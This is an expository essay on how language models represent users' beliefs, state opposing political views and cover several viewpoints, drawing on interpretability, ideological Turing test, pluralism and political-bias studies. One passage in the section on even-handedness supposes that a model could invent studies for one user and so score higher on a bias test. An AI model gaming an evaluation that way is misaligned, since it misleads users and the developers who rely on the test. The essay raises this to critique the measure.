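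Those models are old, but later ones had similar problems. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) recount in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored zero on stories that a program selected for being difficult. They also note that human adults sometimes fail altered versions, so fragility alone doesn't prove that a model's ability is fake.

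There is less evidence on the latest models. The KaBLE results include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 but nothing from 2026, and Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models, so neither set of percentages should be taken to describe the assistants people use in December 2026. *Frontier models still lag behind humans* reran an older test, in which the model reads a conversation and works out who knows what, on frontier models from 2026. The models did worse than graduate students on a sample of 174 of the test's 870 sets of questions.

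### Reading and editing a model's activations

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone how it distinguishes a belief from a fact, so they examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. At each token, each layer produces a list of these numbers, often thousands long. We can think of the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers train it on texts where they know the answer and then test it on new ones. Andreas's classifier, which picked out the type of author in the imaginary encyclopedia, was a linear probe. In 2024 Zhu, Zhang and Wang used probes on stories and found that a probe could read a character's belief from a language model's activations. Altering those activations could also change the model's answers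 about beliefs.

A probe shows that information is present at some point in the network, but not that the model uses it there. For that, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the model on two texts, copy part of the activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. If $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ the one from the other text, the edited activation is

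$$h_{\text{new}} = h + RR^{\top}(h' - h)$$

where the columns of $R$ are a few perpendicular directions. Only the part of the activation along those directions changes, and everything else stays as it was. The method called Distributed Alignment Search trains $R$ to find the few directions whose exchange best controls the answer, without changing the model itself.

### Blue for Anna, red for the world

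Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used this method in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* to find where a model separates belief from reality. Their basic text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue", and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Given a few examples in the prompt, three models from different families got the belief right in 90% to 98% of cases and the reality right in 97% to 100%.

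Steele and colleagues found that the model splits the representation of a belief between two places, rather than storing "blue" with a tag that marks it as a belief. The first place, which they call the value slot, is a small set of directions at the token that names the colour, and it holds the value. Swapping the value slot between a text that says "blue" and one that says "red" changes the answer from blue to red.

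The important test was whether directions trained on questions about Anna's belief would also control questions about reality. Steele and colleagues measured this as a transfer score, which in simplified form is

$$T = \frac{f_{\text{other}} - f_{\text{random}}}{f_{\text{own}} - f_{\text{random}}}$$

where $f$ is how often the exchange changes the answer, on the other kind of question, on the kind it was trained for, or with random directions. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 1 means full control. Across the three models the scores averaged 0.87 to 0.95. The slot therefore works almost equally well for beliefs and for facts, and the directions that control the value do not decide which of the two the model reports.

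The model chooses between belief and reality in the second place, at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call the router. To isolate this choice, they took a text about a different object in a different colour, such as "Tom believes the bowl is green", and copied a few directions from it into a question about the cup that the model would normally answer with the true colour, red. If those directions carried a colour, the answer would become green, but if they carried only the choice between belief and reality, it would become blue, the colour Anna believes the cup to be. Every time, the answer was the colour Anna believed the cup to be.

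The opposite exchange turned belief answers into reality answers just as reliably. The directions for belief and reality are different, and using one set in place of the other recovered at most 28% of the effect. The model also depends on these directions when nothing is copied in. Removing the belief router cut OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

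In one Qwen model, a linear probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. This information is in the same place as the slot, but the directions that control the answer don't carry it. A researcher using only the probe would probably have concluded that the model stores a labelled belief at the colour word.

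### Working out a belief that nobody has stated

If the user never says what she thinks of a new reactor design, the assistant has to infer it. Steele and colleagues give a simple example of this kind of inference. Anna paints a cup blue, then Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna paint the cup but doesn't see Ben do it, so she should still think it is blue.

Models store inferred beliefs in much the same slot as stated ones. In the models without assistant training, directions trained on one kind controlled the other with scores of 0.74 to 0.97, though in one assistant-trained Qwen model, directions trained on stated beliefs scored only 0.47 on inferred ones. But models form the two kinds differently. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the inferred belief changed in about 99% of cases, while a stated belief almost never changed when they added a sentence about what the person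 saw. For the inferred kind, Steele and colleagues draw on earlier work by Prakash and colleagues, who found that when answering, a model looks back to the action the character observed.

This ability appeared between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Three models of about 3 billion failed, mostly by favouring whichever colour came last, while three of about 7 billion succeeded regardless of order. Size was not the only factor, since four worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B to 87% and removed its dependence on order. On the other task, where Anna's belief conflicts with a stated reality, examples made the same model worse. The smallest models seem able to work out a belief when shown how, but not to keep to it when a stated fact conflicts with it.

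Beliefs about beliefs were harder still. When Anna knows that the cup is red and that Ben thinks it is blue, Qwen2.5-7B without assistant training correctly said what Anna thinks Ben believes only 9% of the time, compared with 94% for the assistant version. Guiding the model without assistant training through the two steps raised its accuracy to about 99%, so assistant training probably made an existing ability easier to use. An assistant needs this ability to explain, for example, what nuclear supporters get wrong about our user's reasons.

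### What a coloured cup leaves out

The stimuli are very simple, and most use a handful of colours, common objects and a few sentence patterns. Steele and colleagues repeated the slot test with materials in place of colours and got a score of 0.94. They also found that a router trained on "believes" worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", though they checked this in just one model. All the interventions used models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

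A more serious limit of the experiment, as evidence about misinformation, is that the model can get the cup's color only from the two-sentence text that also gives Anna's belief. The experiment therefore shows that a model can separate two claims in its context. With the claim about Fukushima, the user's belief is in the context, but the facts are mostly in the model's weights. The same is true of KaBLE's false statements, which models have trouble with.

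The two findings may be connected, though this is a conjecture. With a bare prompt such as "The cup is", which mentions neither Anna nor reality, models usually gave the true colour. KaBLE's question about the user's own belief may sometimes leave the router in this default position, so that the model answers about the world. That would fit Nguyen and Salim's explanation well. However, Steele and colleagues didn't study users' beliefs about real facts, and the attention experiment didn't identify a router.

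### Paintings, photographs and Python

The router seems to handle several kinds of context, rather than being specific to understanding minds. In the companion paper *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) extended the experiment to other contexts where a thing can differ from how it really is, such as paintings, dreams, the past and "if things were different". They trained directions to control one kind of context and applied them unchanged to the others. The average transfer scores were 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71 in three model families of about 3 billion parameters. All three exceeded 0.7, the threshold they had set in advance for calling it one mechanism, though two did so only narrowly. Paintings transferred least well to the other contexts, and belief did not stand out from the rest.

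Sahin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They studied attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, in two larger models. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on before it moves to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. They also wrote a short Python program in which a variable either keeps a copy of an old list or follows the list as it changes. Alice's belief, the photograph and the variable may each be out of date.

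Mostly the same heads signalled outdated information in all three cases, and a later group of heads fetched the answer. Sahin and colleagues calculated the difference in the first group's activity between up-to-date and outdated photographs, then added that difference while the model answered questions about Alice. This shifted its answers towards the alternative location slightly more than adding the difference from belief stories did. The difference from Python had 75% of the effect of the one from belief stories. Transfer from belief stories to the other two tasks was weaker. The belief-story difference had 68% of the effect of the photograph difference on questions about photographs, and 36% of the effect of the Python difference on questions about Python.

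A shared mechanism on these tasks doesn't show that models only do bookkeeping and don't understand beliefs, since, as Sahin and colleagues caution, they may also have mechanisms specific to minds. For an assistant, good bookkeeping would be enough to avoid mixing up the user's claims with its own. It matters more whether the bookkeeping stays accurate when the material is messier than a truck with two possible locations.

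### From single claims to whole viewpoints

A viewpoint is useful because its claims are connected, but most of these experiments deliberately use unconnected beliefs. For example, if we know that Anna thinks the cup is blue, we can't infer anything else about her.

The companion paper contains a hint about whether a model that reports a claim also reasons from it. Qwen2.5-3B learned a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Steele and colleagues then edited the directions that control which colour the model reports. The model named the new colour every time but still sent the object to the person who should get objects of the old colour. A different set of directions controlled the recipient. The two were less separate in a second model, where editing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time. If something similar happens with real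 opinions, a model might state the user's view correctly but reason from a different one, and a test that only asks the model to restate the view would miss this.

Storing claims is easier for models than deriving them. GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 70B kept track of eight objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting, without mixing any up. When they had to derive the painted colours from a rule, their accuracy ranged from 90% to 100%, and the small Llama 8B scored only 31%. Models also had trouble with possible beliefs. When told that someone believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, they tended to treat the possible belief as the same as the actual one. An assistant that did this would be poor at imagining how our user might respond to an argument she hasn't met.

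*OmniToM* comes closer to the real task because models must list everything that each character in a story believes. The benchmark contains 895 stories and more than 22,000 labelled beliefs. The nine models tested made errors mainly in working out who could know or share a belief, and whether it was stated in the text or only implied.

What people say is also imperfect evidence of what they care about. In the simulated conversations of *Mind or Message?* (2026), each agent had hidden priorities that its partner tried to infer. Agents correctly predicted their partners' reported beliefs about these priorities 72.5% of the time, but the beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. The agents had followed the conversation well but learned much less about each other's priorities. Our user may talk mostly about radiation deaths and care most about future generations. An assistant that tracks only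 what she says could then defend her weakest reason as if it were her main one.

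## Stating an opposing view as its holders would

An assistant can get someone's conclusion right and still misrepresent them. Suppose our user asks for the case for nuclear power, and the assistant writes this:

> Nuclear power is perfectly safe, and nobody died at Fukushima. People who worry about radiation don't understand the science. We need cheap electricity to keep the economy growing, and by the time the waste becomes a problem, somebody will have solved it.

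Here is a version that I'd expect more supporters to sign:

> Every source of electricity harms somebody. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people a year, while nuclear power has about the same death rate as most renewables. I worry about what we leave to our descendants too, but a hotter climate worries me more than nuclear waste does. New reactors are expensive, though a fair comparison should include the cost of supplying power when the wind drops. Fukushima was a disaster, but evacuating so many people did more harm than the radiation.

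Both statements reach the same conclusion, so a yes-or-no question about reopening a reactor wouldn't distinguish them. Their reasons differ, since the first leaves out climate and air pollution and adds contempt for the other side. They also weigh safety and cost differently. The first relies on absolute safety and cheap power, while the second compares risks and treats cost as a difficulty. Some supporters do say that nobody died, so the first statement is not entirely invented.

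Neither statement shows the range of opinion among supporters. Some want many new reactors, some only want to keep the old ones running, and some care mostly about not importing gas.

A statement of a view has fidelity if it gives its holders' conclusions, their reasons, and the weight they put on each reason. For a group's view, it must also give the range of opinion within the group. A faithful statement may be weaker than the strongest possible case, which debaters call a "steel man", because people often hold views for mediocre reasons. Developers test separately for equal treatment, which does not guarantee fidelity because a model could caricature both sides equally.

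### Caplan's test

The economist Paul Krugman told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, responded by proposing a way to test that claim. His June 2011 post (Econlib, 2011; also on Bet On It as *The Ideological Turing Test*) adapts the Turing Test, in which a judge questions a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In the ideological version, someone poses as a believer in a view they reject, and real believers try to spot the impostor.

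Caplan proposed to join five liberal social scientists with PhDs in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting, and whoever fooled more voters would win. Even a perfect impostor would get about one vote in six, because voters would be guessing at random.

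Caplan called the ability to pass an ideological Turing test "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom", but not a perfect criterion. He also wanted the test to compare similar people, so economists would answer questions about economics, and professors would not be compared with talk-show hosts.

Keeping the writer's own views secret matters. When the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin tried to write as a liberal, more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he blamed this partly on readers already knowing he was a libertarian and being on their guard.

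### How well people do

*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) used single written reasons instead of a chat room. The researchers recruited 600 people, 100 on each side of three British controversies: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person imagined talking to someone on each side and wrote three reasons for each side that such a person might give. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

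All ratings in this table come from people who hold the view being imitated. An imitation passes the absolute test if the rater answers "agree" or "strongly agree". It passes the relative test if its rating is at least as high as the average rating that holders gave their own side's genuine reasons, rounded to a whole point.

| View | Average rating, reasons by holders | Average rating, imitations by opponents | Imitations passing, absolute | Imitations passing, relative |
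|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |

In every row, opponents' imitations scored lower than reasons from people who held the view, though often only slightly. Vegans appear very poor at imitating non-vegans on the absolute test but fine on the relative one, because non-vegans were lukewarm even about their own side's reasons. Their average rating of 4.49 rounds down to 4, "neither agree nor disagree", so a neutral rating was enough to pass the relative test.

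People who said they often read or argued about the topic were no better at the test, and on veganism they did worse by the absolute criterion. For veganism and Brexit, the researchers also asked people what they thought of their opponents, and those who passed were less likely to think them ignorant or immoral.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study in which 902 Democrats and Republicans each wrote at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". Half were telling the truth and half were pretending to belong to the other party, with a bonus for anyone who convinced most readers. Then 746 other partisans each read 16 statements and earned money for telling real from fake. They did no better than chance, even with statements that claimed to come from their own party, and their confidence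 was unrelated to their accuracy.

### What a pass leaves open

Readers may fail to tell real partisans from fake ones because the writers imitate very well or because the readers judge very badly. Both probably contributed in the American study. A statistical classifier sorted the same statements correctly about 70% of the time, so the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed. Writing a hundred words is also fairly easy when everyone knows which party wants to limit immigration. An hour of Caplan's questions would be harder, because the impostor would have to work out what a believer thinks about something the slogans don't cover.

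A pass also doesn't show that the imitator has found the reasons people hold the view. When Brand and colleagues asked raters whether they agreed with a reason, non-vegans agreed slightly more with the reasons for veganism (4.55) than with those against it (4.49). The reasons they rate highest therefore don't fully explain why they eat meat. Similarly, our user might agree that cooling towers are ugly but oppose nuclear power for unrelated reasons.

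The researchers also edited the reasons before anyone rated them. They put every reason in the first person and removed sarcasm, including a remark about "idiots" who think vaccines will make them magnetic. This was sensible for a test of content, but contempt is one of the most common ways to misstate an opponent's view, and after the edits, raters could no longer mark a reason down for it.

These gaps matter more for a language model than for a person, because language models are best at fluent imitation. A model could win the vote every time with the same competent paragraph about climate change. Because the judges see one statement at a time, they would never learn that the model can imitate only one kind of nuclear supporter.

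### Computing caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) measures caricature without human judges. It defines caricature as exaggerating what sets a group apart, at the expense of responding meaningfully to the topic. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote online forum comments as 15 personas, such as "a conservative", on topics from health to abortion. For comparison, it also wrote as "a person" on each topic, and as each persona with no topic.

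The method begins by checking whether a classifier can tell the persona's comments from those of "a person". If it can't, there is no caricature. The next step finds the words that distinguish the persona without a topic from the topic without a persona. A separate network turns these words, in their sentences, into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for text with similar meaning. Subtracting the average for the topic words from the average for the persona words gives a direction that runs from topic to persona. Let $c$ be how closely a set of comments points in that direction, on average. The exaggeration score is

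$$E = \frac{c_{\text{persona on topic}} - c_{\text{person on topic}}}{c_{\text{persona, no topic}} - c_{\text{person on topic}}}$$

A score of 0 means the comments read like anyone's comments on the topic, and 1 means they read like the persona talking about itself. If $c$ were 0.3 for the persona on the topic, 0.1 for "a person" and 0.5 for the persona without a topic, the score would be $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$.

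GPT-4 exaggerated most on broad, uncontroversial topics. In the forum experiment, the conservative, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most exaggerated. For example, GPT-4 wrote about identity when asked for a nonbinary person's comment on computers and electronics. Cheng and colleagues recommend more specific topics, so "What would a conservative say about reopening this reactor?" should work better than "What would a conservative say about energy?"

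A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. When GPT-4 simulated a woman without being given a topic, she praised her new vacuum cleaner, yet the woman persona scored low. The measure would also work poorly on our nuclear power example, because the words that mark an opponent are largely the same as those that mark the topic.

### Parties pushed apart

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, compared models' ideas of the American parties with survey answers. In the survey, Democrats and Republicans placed themselves on scales, such as one from government health insurance (1) to private insurance (7). Six models, including GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B, then said where each party stands. If Republicans are higher on the scale, the exaggeration is the $\gamma$ in

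$$\text{model's Republican} = \text{real Republican} + \gamma\,(\text{real Republican} - \text{real Democrat})$$

where each term is an average position. If real Republicans average 5, real Democrats average 3 and the model puts Republicans at 6, then $\gamma$ is 0.5. A positive $\gamma$ means that the model has the direction right but stretches the distance.

The models could mimic the parties' positions, but they often exaggerated them more than human respondents did when asked the same question. The comparison with people matters because a party's platform may really be more extreme than its average voter's views. Warning the models about the error, or asking them for reasons, reduced the exaggeration but did not eliminate it.

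Giving a model more information about a person can make it exaggerate that person's views. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models reply to posts on X as 1,186 real users, whose actual replies the researchers already had. When DeepSeek knew only that a user leaned Republican, about 45% of its replies matched that leaning. When it also had the user's profile and past posts, 95% did. But the share of neutral replies it wrote for politically neutral users fell from 71% to 13%. Across the models, the extra material tended to make replies more extreme and more toxic, with too many hashtags and emojis, and the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. The models got better at matching users' leanings but expressed them too strongly, since real partisans don't make every reply partisan. A classifier, not the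 users themselves, judged the politics of each reply.

### Speaking as a partisan

If models understood partisans well, a message in a party's own language might persuade its supporters better than an ordinary one. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on 4,955 Americans in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. GPT-4 wrote messages on vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations, either as a partisan or without a role. Compared with messages written without a role, those written as a partisan of the reader's own party moved opinion about 1.2 points further on a 100-point scale when they argued for a position, and about 1.3 points less when they argued against one. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

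Readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have captured the parties' real beliefs, or may have reduced each party to its most common opinion. The study's design probably contributed too, because GPT-4 had to avoid overt party cues and argue both sides of each issue in each role. As a result, some messages written in the role of a Democrat claimed that elections are rigged. The role-playing messages were still more persuasive than those of professional political consultants on some issues, so a message can evidently persuade a group without sounding like one of its members.

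All these models are old by now. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) included two more recent ones, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. They asked the models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom and measured how far the answers shifted between a left-wing and a right-wing prompt. Telling most models to answer as someone on the left or right shifted their answers only a little. Showing them up to nine political questions already answered from one side had a larger effect.

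The researchers then reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the conservative answer. A model that had taken on a viewpoint would reverse its answers too. Most models instead shifted the wrong way, which suggests they were responding to something about the format. The two GPT-5 models shifted correctly in both versions and in all six languages tested, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed its answers in English. Newness and size don't fully explain the results, since Gemma 2 2B, an older and tiny model, also passed the reversal check.

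This is good evidence that some newer models can reach a side's conclusions on questions they were not shown. It doesn't show whether they can give the side's reasons or the weight it places on each, because the models only answered yes or no. A large shift in a model's answers also isn't always accurate. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that richer descriptions of a persona typically pushed larger models' answers further from their defaults. But when a change in the prompt's format shifted answers, it brought them clearly closer to what the persona should say in 18 of 48 comparisons and clearly further away in 15.

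### The range within a group

If 20% of a group disagrees with the rest, a model answering as many different members of the group should express the minority opinion about a fifth of the time. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models for the opinions of various Americans on abortion and immigration, and found that the models severely under-represented minority opinions.

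They suggest an explanation. Say a model gives the majority opinion with probability $q$, the share of the group holding it is $p$, and the model scores whenever its answer matches a randomly chosen member's. Its chance of a match is

$$r = qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

Suppose 80% of a group holds one opinion and 20% holds another. A model that gives the two opinions in those proportions will match a randomly chosen member 68% of the time, while one that always gives the majority opinion will match 80% of the time. The best strategy for guessing one member's opinion is therefore never to give the minority opinion.

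I doubt this explains much about pre-training, where a model scores best by assigning probabilities that match the real proportions. The argument fits post-training better, where raters reward whole answers. It would also fit the finding that the model trained with human feedback gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

Models narrow the range of reasons as well as conclusions. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by models across 195 New York Times debates. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% appeared only once within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Most of the models' arguments also appeared in the human essays, so the problem was mainly repetition. The models were given no persona and took strong stances less often than people did, so models can be too mild by default, even though they can be too extreme when given a persona.

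Models are good at estimating a group's average judgment, however. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked GPT models what share of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic, and checked the answers against ratings from at least 50 members of each group. A single model estimate was more accurate than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. One person's view can differ widely from the group average, and the models' estimates varied much less. The study tested toxicity ratings rather than political views, and an accurate average gives little information about how far members disagree.

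### Asking the people who hold the view

Very few studies ask people who hold a view whether they would accept a model's statement of it as their own. Hackenburg and colleagues came close by asking readers to identify the speaker's party, but their messages had a different purpose. The American study of Democrats and Republicans used GPT-4 only as a reader, and found it even easier to fool than people. There is therefore no good estimate of a current assistant's pass rate to compare with the human rates.

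The closest recent evidence comes from *DOCKET* (2026), which compared models' claims with what real people wrote in feedback on proposed US regulations. Only 21% to 33% of the models' claims agreed or conflicted with any real commenter's claim, and 15% to 20% agreed with at least one. Another model did the matching, though it agreed with a human check on 86.5% of 52 pairs. An unmatched claim could still be faithful, because commenters might accept a point that none of them made, but only asking them would show whether they do.

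Researchers could test how well a model states the case for nuclear power by asking supporters to list their reasons and divide 100 points among them, then having the model predict the points. If a supporter gives climate 50, air pollution 30 and cost 20, and the model gives climate 10, air pollution 20 and cost 70, the model has misplaced 50 of the 100 points. Supporters could also read the model's statement, mark what is missing and question the model as in Caplan's chat room. Repeating this with many supporters would show whether the model's versions vary as much as the supporters' own reasons do. The points would be only a rough guide, since people can be wrong about their own motives, but they would show when a model presents someone who worries about the climate as someone who just wants cheap electricity.

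## Covering several views in one answer, and where balance is wrong

When a user asks "Should we build new reactors?" without requesting a particular view, an assistant has to decide which views to include, even if it can state any single view of nuclear power faithfully. It could survey the debate, answer from one position, or just say yes. Each can be a fair way to handle disagreement, depending on what the answer is for.

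### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave names and definitions to these options. In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues use the term for the set of all reasonable answers to a question, and an answer has Overton pluralism if it contains all of them. For example:

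> Some people want many new reactors because they emit little carbon and run in any weather. Others would keep the old reactors but put new money into wind and solar, which they expect to be cheaper. A third group wants no reactors, because they think we have no right to leave radioactive waste to people who cannot object.

Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully follows whatever perspective the user specifies. If she asks how someone who puts the climate first would answer, she might get this:

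> Yes. A hotter climate is the worst thing we could leave to our descendants, and we need every source of power that helps prevent it.

Distributional pluralism is a property of many answers taken together. If half the population would say yes, 30% no and 20% "not sure", a model that answers 100 times should give those answers about 50, 30 and 20 times. Any single answer could be as short as this:

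> Yes.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest Overton pluralism for advice, steerable pluralism for jobs such as writing assistance, and distributional pluralism for simulating a population, for example to test a survey. A user who asked a distributionally pluralistic model for advice would in effect get the opinion of a randomly chosen person from that population.

Success at one of these doesn't imply success at another. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model can generate a great variety of answers without covering the views people hold. They also show that a model can match a population's overall views perfectly and get every group in it wrong. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 80% of one and 20% of the other want more car-free streets. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall share, 50%, right. Wu and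 Bodhwani sorted 29 studies that compared models with real people's views, and only four dealt with Overton pluralism.

### Measuring coverage

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, the largest of these efforts, in which people both supply the viewpoints and judge the answers. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Participants wrote a short statement of their view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their perspective.

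The researchers then grouped participants who had voted alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and an answer covers that viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, "mostly represented". For a question $x$ with a set of viewpoints $W(x)$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints in } W(x) \text{ that the answer covers}}{\text{number of viewpoints in } W(x)}$$

For example, the votes showed six viewpoints on gun control. Suppose an answer represents only the 61% of participants who want stricter laws and the 5% who hold a mixed position. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of participants raises the score to 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. A model loses little weighted score by leaving out small groups, but the unweighted score counts a view held by 5% of participants as much as the majority's.

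The models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. An answer that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, which implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints and the models covered a little over two. Coverage reached only 0.687 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it. On the weighted score, DeepSeek V3 was the only model to beat a hypothetical answer that represents only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues think large groups may be hard to satisfy because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

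These models are no longer current, and repeating the study for every new one would be expensive. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions. The predictions ranked the models much as people did, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.329 on the predicted ratings but only 0.226 on the actual ones, the second-lowest score of the eight, so a developer who relied on predictions alone could badly misjudge a particular model.

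The coverage score drops when users reveal their own beliefs, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*.

### Training for coverage

Answers cover few viewpoints partly because prompts don't explicitly ask for several. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, scored how well answers covered a list of reference viewpoints. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters averaged 16.6 when the prompt only hinted at several perspectives and 27.2 when it explicitly asked for them.

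They then trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward had three parts: the share of reference viewpoints that the answer matched, the share of the answer's own viewpoints that were distinct, and a small bonus for format. Each viewpoint in the answer could match only one reference viewpoint, and vice versa, so wording the same idea five ways earned credit only once. Training raised the average to 46.7, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-OSS, nearly seven times as large, by 37.4% in relative terms.

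One weakness is that a model generated the reference viewpoints, though people reviewed them afterwards. The reward also doesn't measure whether people who hold a view would accept how the answer states it, or whether the answer's claims are true. A model that tends to caricature views could therefore learn to cover more of them and still caricature each one.

### Even-handedness and political bias

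Developers mostly test for something narrower, equal treatment of the political left and right. In the Paired Prompts test, described in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a model gets two versions of the same request from opposing sides, such as one for the Democratic approach to healthcare and one for the Republican approach. There are 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks range from essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria:

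- even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence in both answers
- opposing perspectives, meaning whether an answer acknowledges the other side
- refusals

In November 2025, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores for two later Claude models, 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The better models now score too close to 100% for the test to distinguish between them.

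A model can score well on even-handedness and still cover few views in any one answer, so even-handedness is not the same as Overton pluralism. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Leaving out opposing views is reasonable when the user has asked for a one-sided essay.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers along with others. When GPT-5 graded the same material, the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Where they differed, according to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, or in which one answer was clearly more persuasive.

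A bigger gap is that the evaluation doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose that in a pair of prompts, one user asks for evidence that radiation from Fukushima killed thousands, and the other asks for evidence that it didn't. A truthful model can give the second user far more evidence, so a grader looking for evidence of similar strength would mark the model down. A model that invented a few studies for the first user might score higher. Anthropic chose political topics rather than purely factual ones, but the problem could easily arise in one category of prompts, where users ask what research supports a position.

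OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach and scores single answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for just one
- refusing without a good reason

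OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, of which o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107) scored worst. Charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts produced the most.

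OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, the estimate would allow for bias in almost a tenth of the political ones.

The test leaves out web search, where the choice of sources may matter more than the wording. It has one advantage over Paired Prompts on accuracy, since correcting a user's facts doesn't count as dismissing her. But the fourth fault applies only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so someone has to decide which questions qualify before grading starts. If the grader wrongly classifies the number of radiation deaths as such a question, it will penalise the right answer.

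### What readers find slanted or fair

Both companies used models as graders. The Model Slant study instead asked more than 10,000 Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 judgments. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, apparently because the model then used more ambivalent words. Models were poor at predicting whether people would find another model's answer biased, which is a reason for caution about automated grading.

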